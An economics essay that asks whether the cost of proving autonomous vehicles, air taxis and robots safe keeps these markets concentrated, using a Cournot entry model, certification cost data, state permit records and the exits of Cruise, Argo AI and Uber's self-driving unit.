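Suppose several firms sell identical self-driving kits for trucks. If they charged only what a kit costs to build, truck operators would buy 300,000. Sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, and nobody buys once it is $120,000 above the production cost. Multiplying 300,000 by $120,000 gives the market size, *S*, of $36 billion. The firms couldn't earn that much, because they can't sell 300,000 kits at the highest price. Even a monopoly would earn only a quarter of it.

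The derivation follows *Static Models of Oligopoly*. Let *p* be the price above production cost, as a fraction of $120,000, and let *X* be total sales, counting each kit as $120,000. Demand is then

*p = 1 − X/S*

In this model, known as Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to sell and takes its rivals' sales as given. A firm that sells *x* earns *x(1 − X/S)* before its fixed cost. If it sells slightly more, it earns the price on the extra kits, but it also pushes the price down for the kits it was already selling. It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

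*1 − X/S = x/S*

With *n* identical firms, *X* = *nx*, so each firm sells *x* = *S*/(*n* + 1) at a price of 1/(*n* + 1). It therefore earns *S*/(*n* + 1)². New firms enter as long as this covers *F*, the fixed cost of entry, so entry stops at

*n = √(S/F) − 1*

| Fixed cost of entry | Number of firms | Price above production cost | Kits sold in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 billion | 11 | $10,000 | 275,000 |
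| $1 billion | 5 | $20,000 | 250,000 |
| $4 billion | 2 | $40,000 | 200,000 |

With five firms, for example, each sells 50,000 kits at $20,000 above production cost, which exactly recovers the $1 billion it spent to enter. A sixteenfold rise in the fixed cost, from the top row to the bottom, cuts the number of firms from 11 to two. The number of firms falls proportionally less than the fixed cost rises because prices go up when firms have fewer rivals, which helps the remaining firms cover the higher cost.

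The formula rarely gives a whole number. *Cournot Industry Performance* states the condition more exactly: *n* firms can cover their fixed costs, but *n* + 1 could not. At a fixed cost of $2 billion, the formula gives 3.2. Three firms enter and earn $2.25 billion each, for a profit of $250 million after the fixed cost. They can keep this profit because a fourth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to $1.44 billion, too little to cover the fixed cost.

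Having few firms is not necessarily bad for society, because each new firm repeats much of the same validation work and takes some of its customers from existing firms. According to *Static Models of Oligopoly*, if the fixed cost is one sixty-fourth of the market size, seven firms enter, although three would be best once entry costs are counted. But this result assumes identical products. If competing firms find different ways to make machines safer, an extra firm is worth more than the model predicts.

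### When the cost isn't paid once

In the model, every firm has the same production cost, pays *F* once, knows in advance what it will earn and competes by choosing how much to sell. If firms competed on price instead, two firms with identical kits would undercut each other until the price fell to the production cost. Neither would recover its fixed cost, so only one firm would enter. If buyers saw the kits as different, each firm could charge its own customers more, and the market might support more firms.

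The fixed cost *F* also has to be sunk, meaning that firms can't recover it. *The Nature of Costs and the Number of Firms at Cournot Equilibrium* (Vickers, 1989) showed that if firms can recover their fixed costs, many different numbers of firms may be stable. Validation fits the sunk-cost assumption fairly well.

The cost of validation only partly fits the assumption of a single payment, because some of it, such as the pay of remote assistants, rises with every machine. If this adds $12,000 to the cost of each kit, the market size falls to about $29 billion, and with an entry cost of $1 billion the number of firms drops from five to four. But a small firm pays no more per kit than a large one, so this kind of cost doesn't favour large firms.

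The effect changes again if a firm has to validate its product separately in each city. Suppose the $36 billion market consists of 36 equal cities, and validation costs $28 million in each, or about $1 billion in all. Each city still supports five firms, but the five can differ from city to city. A newcomer can start in one city for $28 million and use its earnings there to pay for validation in the next.

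Real costs lie between these cases. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, validates its software route by route. According to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora expanded to ten driverless trucks in December 2025, then cut the number early in 2026, partly to free capacity for validating new routes. Each new route therefore adds some cost, but the company also argued that American interstate highways are similar enough for it to add routes quickly. If that is right, most of the validation work applies to every route, and the cost is closer to a single payment.

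A cost that recurs with each vehicle model favours firms that use the same system in many models. Aurora supplies its self-driving system for trucks from Volvo and PACCAR, so the two truck makers share its cost. Volvo still has to validate its own vehicle software before its trucks can run without a driver. Sharing the cost lets more truck makers enter the market, but may leave only a few suppliers of self-driving systems.

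Testing updates adds to the fixed cost for as long as the product is on sale. A firm that spends $1 billion before launch and $100 million a year on testing updates over the next ten years spends $2 billion in total, ignoring interest. At that cost, the market supports three firms instead of five. The later payments are a smaller obstacle than the same sum up front, because a firm can stop paying if its product fails.

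### Why an established firm has the advantage

In the model, all firms are the same size and pay the same entry cost, so it can explain why there are few firms but not why an established firm should beat a newcomer. Several factors it leaves out make validation more expensive for the newcomer.

One reason is the wait before the first sale. If a firm spends $1 billion today and starts selling in five years, investors who want 8% a year need $1.47 billion back. A start-up whose investors want 20% has to earn $2.49 billion for the same work. The wait can also be much longer. Joby, an American maker of electric air taxis, applied for certification in November 2018, according to Aviation Week's *AAM Leaders Grapple With Traditional Aerospace Issues*. In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed the category in which it would certify such aircraft. The change most affected the companies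 that had made the most progress. Eight years after Joby applied, the process was only "entering its final stretch" (Moadel, 2026, *Joby Is Still Down 56% in 2026*).

Rogers (2025) argues in *Regulating the Innovators*, a study of medical devices, that delay also increases the outside money a firm needs, which is hardest on inexperienced firms with little capital. Investors may refuse to provide it at any interest rate, because they can't easily judge whether a half-finished safety case will succeed. A rich parent company can solve this problem. When Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, its parent, Alphabet, was to supply $13 billion of it, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). The German air taxi makers Lilium and Volocopter told Urban Air Mobility News that the lack of state loan guarantees was hurting their programmes just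 as certification came closer. Some independent firms are still well funded. Aurora ended 2025 with nearly $1.5 billion in cash and investments, after a year in which its revenue was $3 million.

Experience with regulators is another advantage. A firm that has been through an approval knows which evidence the authority accepted and which questions it asked. Rogers found that relaxing the rules for a device helped firms with little regulatory experience the most, and inferred that such knowledge stays inside firms. Newcomers can hire people with some of this knowledge, but recruiting a few experts doesn't give them a working department. Lilium's programme chief, Yves Yemsi, had led the quality team for Airbus's A350 airliner. He told New Atlas that certifying the design of Lilium's aircraft was only part of the work, because whole departments of the company also had to meet the required standard.

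Finally, a fleet in service produces evidence for the next validation. To show that its cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a firm needs 275 million miles of driving without a death. An established robotaxi firm with 2,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover that distance in less than three years, and passengers would pay for the driving. A newcomer with 50 test cars, each driving the same distance a year, would need 110 years. The established firm also learns how often each dangerous situation arises. Its advantage shrinks when it changes its sensors or retrains its network.

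These differences make validation a barrier to entry in the stricter sense of a cost that falls more heavily on newcomers than on established firms. New rules can have the same effect if they exempt existing products. Suppose five firms have each paid $1 billion to enter a $36 billion market, and a sixth will enter once the market reaches $49 billion. If a new rule raises the cost of entry to $4 billion for newcomers only, the market has to reach $196 billion before a sixth firm can enter. The five existing firms would by then earn $5.4 billion each. Established firms may therefore support stricter rules for reasons unrelated to safety.

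### When firms raise the cost themselves

According to the formula, a larger market should have more firms. If the market for kits grew from $36 billion to $144 billion while the fixed cost stayed at $1 billion, the number of firms would rise from 5 to 11. The economist John Sutton argued in 1991 that this often doesn't happen, because firms respond to a larger market by increasing their fixed spending. He studied food and drink industries, where much of that spending went on advertising.

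Suppose $200 million of extra testing would persuade enough buyers to raise a firm's market share by five percentage points. The firm won't pay for the tests if all the firms together earn $1 billion, because the extra share is worth only $50 million, but it will if they earn $10 billion, because the share is then worth $500 million. Its rivals then do the same to win back their customers, so market shares return to where they began and every firm has a higher fixed cost. If this competition raised a kit maker's fixed cost from $1 billion to $4 billion as the market quadrupled, the market would still support only five firms. In some versions of the theory, the number of firms falls once a market grows beyond a certain size.

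If Sutton's argument applies to physical AI, relaxing the law would do little to bring in new firms, because customers would still choose the machines with the most convincing safety evidence. Ludwig's remark that Applied Intuition validates mainly to satisfy itself and its customers is consistent with this. But the argument holds only if buyers notice extra safety and pay for it. A freight company can compare accident records and insurance quotes, whereas a robotaxi passenger can hardly tell a death rate of one per 100 million miles from one per 200 million, and may care more about waiting times. In that case, firms would compete by spending to reach more cities and improve their software, which could keep the market just as concentrated even though validation was not the cause.

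### The price of aircraft software

Aviation has the longest record of pricing validation. DO-178C, the guidance for airliner software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and 43 of them concern verification. Synopsys, which sells tools for checking code, estimated that certification typically costs $25 to $100 per line, or up to twice that for the most critical code. At double the typical rate, 100,000 lines would cost between $5 million and $20 million. The estimate covers testing as well as writing and reviewing the requirements, design and test documents, so it includes some work that a careful firm would do anyway.

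A Brazilian company spent four and a half years and 270,560 working hours developing flight-control software, finishing in 2017. The project produced about 170,000 lines of code, or about five lines per engineer per day, compared with a typical 25 to 64 for aircraft software whose failure would have only minor effects. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would have cost $27 million, including design and programming. Its managers had expected it to take 31 months instead of 54, using a general method for estimating software costs that made little allowance for certification work. A newcomer could easily make the same mistake and might not have the money to continue for another two years.

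Certification adds less than these totals to the cost of writing similar software without it. Hilderman, a consultant on the subject, wrote in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (2014) that the previous version of the guidance had raised software certification costs by 20 to 40% and that the new version could add more, but also asked whether firms that had followed the old guidance properly might save money under the new one.

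The FAA commissioned a search for cheaper ways to assure avionics software. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed standards from other industries and found no better alternative. It concluded that avionics software is relatively free from errors, "albeit quite expensive", but found ways to reduce the cost within the existing process. Rockwell Collins saved money by checking detailed models of its software before writing the code, while Airbus and Dassault replaced some tests with mathematical proofs. These large firms can reuse such methods on successive aircraft. A start-up with a single product would have to recover the cost of learning them from that product alone.

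All these figures concern conventional code, and a price per line is no guide to what it costs to validate a neural network.

### What air taxi makers have spent

Air taxis are small electric aircraft that take off vertically. FlightGlobal cites estimates that certifying a design with the FAA costs $1 billion to $2 billion, excluding mass production. The first models from Joby, Archer, Lilium and Volocopter are designed to carry a pilot, so this is the cost of getting a new kind of aircraft approved, not of validating learned software.

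The companies' accounts don't report certification separately. Archer's operating expenses were $509.7 million in 2024, according to Developments Today's *Regulation Is No Longer the Bottleneck*, but that total includes everything from engineers' salaries to the legal department. Developments Today adds that spending typically doubles late in certification, because firms have to build aircraft exactly to the final design, test some of them to destruction and buy tools for production. The production tools aren't part of validation, but a firm has to pay for them at the same time as the destructive tests, which clearly are.

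MiGFlug's *$12 Billion Burned, Zero Passengers Carried* puts Joby's spending on its aircraft at $2.66 billion and Archer's accumulated losses at roughly $2.5 billion. Neither company had finished certification. Lilium raised $1.5 billion before it filed for insolvency in 2024, and Volocopter had raised more than $700 million, according to PhocusWire, before it also became insolvent. Diamond, a Chinese-owned Austrian aircraft maker, rescued Volocopter, which then hoped for European certification in 2026, according to Aerospace America.

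Nearly all the money that Lilium raised was a sunk cost. Archer bought about 300 of Lilium's patents in 2025 for €18 million, roughly 1% of the total raised. However, Lilium's unusual design, which used many small electric fans, may have been harder to certify and finance than its rivals' designs.

Forecasts of when the survivors will run out of money have been unreliable. In February 2026, CleanTechnica's *eVTOL certification is coming but commercial runway isn't* assumed that spending would double and calculated that Joby would face funding pressure by the first half of 2027. In November, Moadel described the company as having billions in the bank and a growing number of shares. Joby could keep going because investors bought new shares, which reduced existing shareholders' stakes.

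### What self-driving developers have spent

Among companies that publish their accounts, Aurora comes closest to working only on self-driving vehicles. Its filings, collected by edgar.tools, show research and development expenses of between $676 million and $745 million each year from 2021 to 2025, or $3.5 billion in total. These expenses include engineering, testing and shares given to employees. Reuters' *Aurora Innovation posts FY net loss of USD 816 million* (2026) attributed the rise in 2025 mainly to those shares and to hardware for development trucks. Aurora's operations used $581 million in cash that year. The company expects that in 2028 it will start generating more cash than it spends.

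Waymo's costs are harder to find because Alphabet reports them in a segment called Other Bets, along with internet services and other ventures. The segment lost $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026). Of this, $2.1 billion was a charge for employees' pay linked to Waymo's higher valuation, and the rest includes the cost of running a taxi service. But Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* explains that the segment excludes some AI research shared across the company. Waymo may benefit from that research without paying for it. In the third quarter of 2026, Other Bets lost another $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, as Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

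A rough calculation gives an idea of the cost of validation, which none of these totals measures. Driving the 275 million miles needed for statistical proof takes 11 million hours at 25 mph. If each test car carries one safety driver at $40 an hour, the wages come to $440 million, before the firm pays for cars, engineers or a second attempt after an update. The 50,000 miles that California requires with a driver take 2,000 hours and cost $80,000 in wages. A start-up could therefore afford the legal mileage but be kept out of the market by the cost of the statistical proof.

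The effect of validation on the number of firms depends on its share of fixed costs. Suppose entering the market for kits costs $3.5 billion, as much as Aurora spent on research and development over five years. A $36 billion market then supports two firms. Abolishing validation would make room for a third if it accounted for half of the entry cost, but not if it accounted for a tenth. Published accounts don't show which share is closer to the truth.

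### When a certificate helps the newcomer

Validation also produces information that buyers want. A building contractor can't tell from a demonstration whether an autonomous excavator is safe. Without evidence, the contractor will tend to choose a famous maker, even if an unknown firm's machine is just as good. A trusted certificate can reduce the unknown firm's disadvantage.

Suppose a safe excavator is worth $400,000 to a contractor and an unsafe one is worth nothing. The contractor thinks a famous firm's machine is 95% likely to be safe, so will pay up to $380,000 for it. The contractor thinks an unknown firm's machine is 50% likely to be safe, so will pay up to $200,000. If only safe machines can get a certificate, either firm's machine is worth $400,000 with one. The certificate therefore adds $200,000 to the value of the unknown firm's machine and only $20,000 to the value of the famous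 firm's. If certification costs each firm $10 million, the unknown firm recovers the money after selling 50 machines, while the famous firm has to sell 500.

The gain depends on how well the certificate screens out unsafe machines. If half of all unsafe machines also pass, a certified machine from the unknown firm is only 67% likely to be safe, and the certificate adds about $67,000 to the machine's value instead of $200,000. A strict test can therefore be worth more than a lenient one to a newcomer whose machines are safe. Insurers may respond as buyers do, so a certificate they trusted could lower the premium of a firm with no claims history.

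Clear rules can also save a newcomer from guessing what evidence will be enough. An established firm can ask the people who handled its last approval, but a start-up without such people may pay for unnecessary tests or leave out one the authority considers essential. A published standard reduces that disadvantage, provided the authority doesn't change its approach partway through, as the FAA did with air taxis.

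Evidence on certificates for physical AI is scarce, but medical devices offer a partial test. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) examines coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open. European regulators required less evidence for new stents than American ones did, so some stents were already in use in Europe during their American trials. European doctors' use of these stents grew and became steadier over time. Use of stents without American trials showed neither pattern, which suggests that buyers value the results of demanding tests.

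This doesn't show that unknown firms benefit more than famous ones. Grennan and Town also thought the trials taught makers and doctors something new, rather than only revealing what the makers already knew. Rogers cites work by Carpenter and colleagues arguing that official review builds demand and encourages entry, although his own results for established types of device suggest the opposite.

Even a certificate that buyers trust can be too expensive for the firm that needs it most. If the excavator certificate cost $1 billion instead of $10 million, the newcomer would have to raise the whole sum before selling its first machine, then sell 5,000 machines to recover it. A cheaper certificate for a limited use, such as digging on fenced sites, would let the newcomer earn some revenue and build a record before paying for the next certificate.

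## Are there few firms in these markets, and is validation the reason?

Only a handful of firms carry passengers or freight on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Few operate in either California, which requires a lot of such firms, or Texas, which until recently required very little, so approval rules are probably not the main cause. The main cause could still be the need to prove a machine safe, which firms face in both states, but it could also be the cost of engineers and vehicles, or the years a firm must survive without much revenue.

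### California's permits

The California State Assembly's June 2026 paper counted 36 companies with a permit to test self-driving vehicles with a driver at the wheel, down from a peak of 58. California DMV (2026) listed 26 on 23 October. The Assembly's figure was probably out of date, because California DMV (2025) had already listed 30 in March 2025.

Six companies may test without a driver. The legislature's paper contradicts itself on how many may deploy, but the DMV's list of 5 November 2026 has four: Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox. Mercedes-Benz's permit is for a motorway system that works in daytime at up to 40 mph and needs a driver ready to take over. Nuro may operate in two counties south of San Francisco, at 25 to 35 mph. Zoox still lacked a deployment permit in the summer. Waymo, the only one with a large service, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September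 2025.

The drop from 26 firms to six and then four is not a failure rate, because some permit holders may never have meant to run a service. Nvidia and Qualcomm, for example, mainly sell chips and software to other firms. Others, such as Aurora and Kodiak, have only just started. They received the first Californian permits to test self-driving trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

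Eleven names on the DMV's March 2025 list were gone from its October 2026 list, and seven new ones had appeared. Two of these changes are probably just renamings. AutoX now calls itself Tensor, and a company called AutoMo is allowed to drive in exactly the same neighbourhoods and at the same hours as Baidu's Apollo was. If so, nine firms left and five arrived, including Audi and Kodiak. But the six firms with permission to test without a driver are the same six as in March 2025. New firms still enter at the cheap first stage, but in almost 20 months none reached the second. California's 50,000-mile minimum can't explain the lack of progress for most of that period, because it took effect only in April 2026.

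The DMV has forced out very few firms. According to the California State Assembly, it has acted against only two, Pony.ai and Cruise. Pony.ai lost its permit after its 2021 crash and again over its test drivers' safety violations, but regained it both times. It is still on the October list, although it now does most of its business in China. The state didn't expel the other firms that left, but they may have found the work too expensive.

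### Texas, where the law asked for little

Until 28 May 2026, Texas required only that driverless vehicles have cameras, carry insurance and be able to obey traffic laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). If permits kept firms out of California, Texas should have had many more firms than California.

Texas attracted a fair number of firms. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 16 that had given the state a plan for how emergency services should deal with their vehicles. But most of the vehicles belonged to a few firms, according to the first figures from the state's new register, which Quartz (2026) and *Waymo dominates autonomous vehicle registrations as Tesla trails behind* (2026) reported at the end of May.

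| Cars and vans | Vehicles | Share | Trucks | Vehicles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 577 | 56% | Aurora | 91 | 45% |
| Avride | 317 | 31% | Gatik | 64 | 32% |
| Nuro | 47 | 5% | Kodiak | 33 | 16% |
| Tesla | 42 | 4% | Waabi | 13 | 6% |
| Zoox | 35 | 3% | | | |
| MOIA (Volkswagen) | 12 | 1% | | | |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares:

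*H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

A market with *n* equal firms has an index of 1/*n*. The index is 0.41 for the cars and vans in the table, equivalent to about 2.4 equal firms, and 0.34 for the trucks, equivalent to about three. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18. The comparison is rough because it uses registered vehicles rather than sales. Nuro and Zoox, for instance, had registered vehicles but were not yet running commercial services in Texas.

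The ranking also changed quickly. Tesla launched its purpose-built Cybercab in Austin in September (Associated Press, *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin*, 2026). By late November it had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, nearly twice Waymo's total in May, including 285 added in a single day (Hale, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, 2026). Riders had spotted only 518, so many may not yet have been in service.

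Tesla's expansion is the clearest sign that state law matters. CBT News' *Tesla logs zero test miles as California robotaxi push stalls* reports that the company has logged 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016, with none since 2019, and had not applied for any permit beyond the first. Waymo logged over 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals before it could charge passengers for driverless rides there. In Texas, Tesla could itself certify that its cars need no driver, though it had earlier classified them as driver assistance, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026).

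But the lighter rules did not bring in many operators. City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* names six firms in the city, of which three, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, have deployed their cars. California also has three firms that may deploy vehicles without a driver, with Nuro in place of Tesla. Tesla is worth over a trillion dollars, so high entry costs are unlikely to keep it out.

Nevada has three newly approved operators too. Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) announced that Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles in the Las Vegas area in its first year, and Waymo and a lesser-known firm, Aviari, up to 1,000 each. If all three ran as many vehicles as they are allowed, Tesla would have five of every seven, so a regulator's fleet limits can also influence market shares.

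California's rules may also reduce entry in Texas, which weakens the comparison between the two states. A developer pays for its software once and hopes to use it across the country. If the rules make California, the largest American car market, harder to reach, expected revenue falls and some firms may never start. Firms in both states also face product liability and federal recalls. Texas is therefore evidence of what happens when a state requires little proof in advance, but not of what would happen if firms needed no proof at all.

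### Trucks, robotaxis in China and humanoids

Texas allowed self-driving trucks for years while California banned them, yet few firms succeeded even in Texas. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, calls the industry of the early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups and R&D projects". Aurora is now the furthest ahead on highways. Mogg reported that by September 2026 its trucks had driven more than half a million miles without a driver, and that it aimed to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Kodiak's trucks still carried an observer between Dallas and Houston.

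Mines are an even better test, because no public authority has to approve a haul truck's software before the truck works on a private site. Komatsu and Caterpillar nevertheless lead the market for driverless haul trucks outside China. They also led the market for large haul trucks with drivers, so their position owes much to their factories, dealers and existing customers.

Three firms, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, dominate China's robotaxi business. Around the end of 2025, each had roughly 1,000 vehicles, counting those abroad. Many Chinese cities have been eager to host them. Europe had almost no commercial driverless service by then. This suggests that approval can influence when a market begins, but not that easier approval brings in many firms, since China has ended up with about as many large operators as the United States.

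China and Europe also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the law. Chinese developers have had generous support from local governments and access to cheap electric cars. Baidu's purpose-built robotaxi, for example, costs about $28,000. A European start-up with the same permits would still lack those advantages.

Of these markets, humanoid robots have the most firms. China's economic planning agency counted more than 150 makers in November 2025 and warned that too many were offering similar products. Most humanoids have gone to laboratories, schools and shows, or to work sites that keep people at a distance, so their makers have had to prove relatively little about safety. That fits the theory that validation limits the number of firms. But humanoid robots are also a new industry, and new industries often attract many firms before most of them fail. In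 California, 58 companies once held permits to test self-driving cars.

Even among humanoid makers, sales are concentrated. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, and two Chinese firms, AgiBot and Unitree, made more than two thirds of them. Both can make robots cheaply in large numbers. A few firms can evidently take most of a market before rigorous safety checks begin.

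### Three developers that gave up

Cruise, Argo AI and Uber's self-driving unit all had rich backers, and all three left the robotaxi business. Their histories help distinguish between causes that we can't tell apart by counting firms.

General Motors owned most of Cruise. In August 2023, days after California let Cruise run a commercial service around the clock in San Francisco, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and hit a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

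On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) when it moved off again. Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car was trying to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes but dangerous when someone is under the car. The crash exposed a gap in validation for a rare situation that engineers could have imagined.

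The DMV then said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had failed to point out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash to the federal government.

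The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere, including in Texas and Arizona, where it could legally have continued. Cruise was testing again with drivers in both states when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in late 2024. General Motors, which had spent over $10 billion on Cruise, cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. It now uses the technology in Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system.

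Cruise lost its permits and much of its public support because of its conduct, but General Motors closed the robotaxi business for financial reasons. Pony.ai lost a Californian permit twice and survived, so General Motors could probably have kept Cruise's robotaxi business going if it had expected a profit.

**Argo AI**, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in October 2022. The immediate cause was money, as Argo had failed to attract new investors, who had doubts about how long the technology would take. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion of its investment, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless vehicles at scale were still a long way off. No regulator had stopped Argo, and it had recently begun driving employees around Miami and Austin without a safety driver.

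Ford moved people and money to driver assistance, as General Motors did two years later. This suggests that validation played an indirect role, since a maker has much less to prove when a driver watches the road. Driver-assistance systems also bring in revenue immediately, because customers buy them with the car. Either reason could explain the decisions on its own, and it isn't clear from the companies' accounts which mattered more.

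Uber tested its cars in Arizona, which required almost nothing of developers. In March 2018 one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Better validation, which no law required, might well have revealed the fault.

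Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash. In 2018, it spent $457 million on research for its self-driving unit and other experimental projects. It sold the unit to Aurora in December 2020, after the pandemic had cut its taxi business, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The crash and a costly lawsuit from Waymo over trade secrets had weakened the project, but Uber sold it when the company needed to stop losing money.

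None of the three large firms that left did so because it couldn't afford a permit. Two had crashes that better testing might have prevented, so too little validation did more visible damage than too much. But these exits show only part of validation's effect, because there is no record of small firms that never started because they couldn't pay to prove their products safe.

Starsky Robotics, a small firm, ran a truck with nobody in it on a Florida highway in 2019 and closed the following year. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote that investors had shown little interest in its safety work, which produced no exciting demonstrations. He also blamed the limits of machine learning. If he was right about investors, validation is harder for small firms to finance than its cost alone would suggest.

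### Money, factories, engineers and data

Aurora's accounts illustrate how long a developer may wait for revenue. The Chinese financial news site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reported that Aurora took in $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $270 million. The company expected revenue to run at about $80 million a year once it had 200 trucks. That is $400,000 per truck, which at $2 a mile would require each truck to drive about 200,000 miles a year.

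Aurora wants freight companies to own the trucks from 2027 and pay it at least $0.85 a mile for the driving. At that minimum rate, a truck driven 200,000 miles a year would bring in $170,000. Aurora has been spending around $700 million a year on research and development, so it would need more than 4,000 trucks to cover that spending alone. Even if validation cost nothing, a developer would have to reach a large scale to pay its engineers.

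Manufacturing limits how quickly Aurora can reach 4,000 trucks. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Roush, which fits Aurora's equipment to trucks, was aiming for a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, building 4,000 would take over four years. Tesla registered 285 vehicles in one day, more than the 201 trucks that all four truck developers together had on the Texas register in May. Owning a car factory is an advantage, though a firm can hire a manufacturer, as Aurora has done.

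The cost of each vehicle is a weaker explanation for concentration, because it falls on small and large firms alike. Hardware prices are also falling, and Aurora expects its second generation to cost less than half as much as the first. Ludwig, of Applied Intuition, told Latent Space that a firm can fit lidar to its test cars, use it to teach the network to judge distance from camera images, and sell cars without it. This lowers the cost of each car but leaves the fixed cost of collecting and using the data, which a large firm spreads over more cars.

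Engineers are a larger fixed cost. Applied Intuition employs about 1,000, or 83% of its staff. At an assumed $300,000 each, they would cost $300 million a year. AI coding tools may reduce the advantage of having so many engineers, because a small team can now produce much more software. Ludwig said these tools had recently become useful even for the low-level code that controls machines, but that people still had to check safety-critical code very carefully. He also said that finding a model's remaining faults gets harder as the model improves. If the cost of writing software keeps falling faster than the cost of checking it, validation will become a larger share of a newcomer's costs.

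Of the other explanations for why there are few firms, data is the hardest to separate from validation. The same mile of driving can supply both examples to train the network and evidence that the car is safe. If a newcomer falls behind Waymo, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from worse software and how much from weaker evidence of safety.

Validation can also increase the capital a firm needs. A firm that takes three more years to assemble a safety case must pay its engineers for that time, and it will record most of their pay as research spending, so validation can matter more than its own budget suggests. Still, a few firms lead in Texas, in the mines and in humanoids even though official checks there are light, which suggests that capital and scale are enough to cause concentration.

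### Many makers, few suppliers

A firm can avoid much of the fixed cost by buying the driving software from someone else. Uber now does this, and plans to put at least 20,000 Lucid Gravity cars with Nuro's driving system on its network (Gil, 2026, *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*). In California, Nuro's driverless test permit covers the Lucid Gravity, and Lucid itself is not on the DMV's list of permit holders. A carmaker can therefore enter the robotaxi market without its own self-driving programme, and a company that once abandoned the technology, as Uber did, can return as a customer.

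Permit counts can miss competitors. Mobileye, for example, has dropped off the DMV's list since March 2025, but Volkswagen's MOIA, whose vans use Mobileye's driving system, has joined it.

Suppliers sell different parts of the work. Applied Intuition sells simulation tools, an operating system and driving software. Its customers include 18 of the 20 largest carmakers outside China. Nvidia sells chips, simulators and driving software, and runs a laboratory that inspects how safely makers have combined their own systems with its technology. Wayve licenses its driving software to carmakers, including Nissan, which plans to use it for driver assistance from its 2027 financial year.

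None of these suppliers can take over all of the validation. A network validated in one car may receive different images in another car whose cameras are mounted higher, and the second car may take longer to stop, so its maker has to test the network in that car. Applied Intuition's operating system also has to run on chips from many companies, which is another reason evidence from one machine only partly applies to the next.

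An example with invented numbers shows how many more firms could enter if they shared software and validation. Suppose entering the $36 billion market for truck kits costs $1 billion, including $800 million for the driving software and its validation. The entry formula allows five firms if each does everything itself. If suppliers provide the software and each truck maker pays only the remaining $200 million, the formula allows 12 makers, ignoring any licence fee.

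Each supplier still has to recover its $800 million. With about 277,000 kits sold across the 12 makers, a single supplier could do so by charging $2,900 a kit, while five suppliers with equal shares would each have to charge $14,400. One supplier is therefore cheapest for the makers, as long as it doesn't abuse its position. A supplier that gains an early lead can also undercut the others, so sharing can reduce competition among suppliers even though it increases competition among makers.

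Ludwig, who used to work on Android, Google's phone software, said that vehicles today resemble phones before Android, when Google had to make its products work on about 50 different operating systems. Android let many companies make smartphones without writing an operating system. It also left the phone industry with two important systems, Google's and Apple's. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion for restricting phone makers that used Android.

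Validation could make vehicle makers even more dependent on a supplier than phone makers are. A phone maker that changes its operating system annoys its customers and has to rewrite some software, while a truck maker that changes its driving system has to assemble new evidence that the truck is safe and may need its approvals again. Once a truck maker has validated one supplier's system, that supplier can raise its price by almost as much as repeating this work would cost. Applied Intuition's founders say customers may license its operating system and use another company's driving software with it, which would reduce the dependence, but the founders have an obvious interest in reassuring buyers.

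Shared software also spreads faults. If Nuro's network fails to recognise some unusual vehicle, all 20,000 Lucid cars may have the same weakness, and Uber might have to stop all of them at once. But the fault would also show up sooner in a larger fleet, and the supplier could correct it for every customer.

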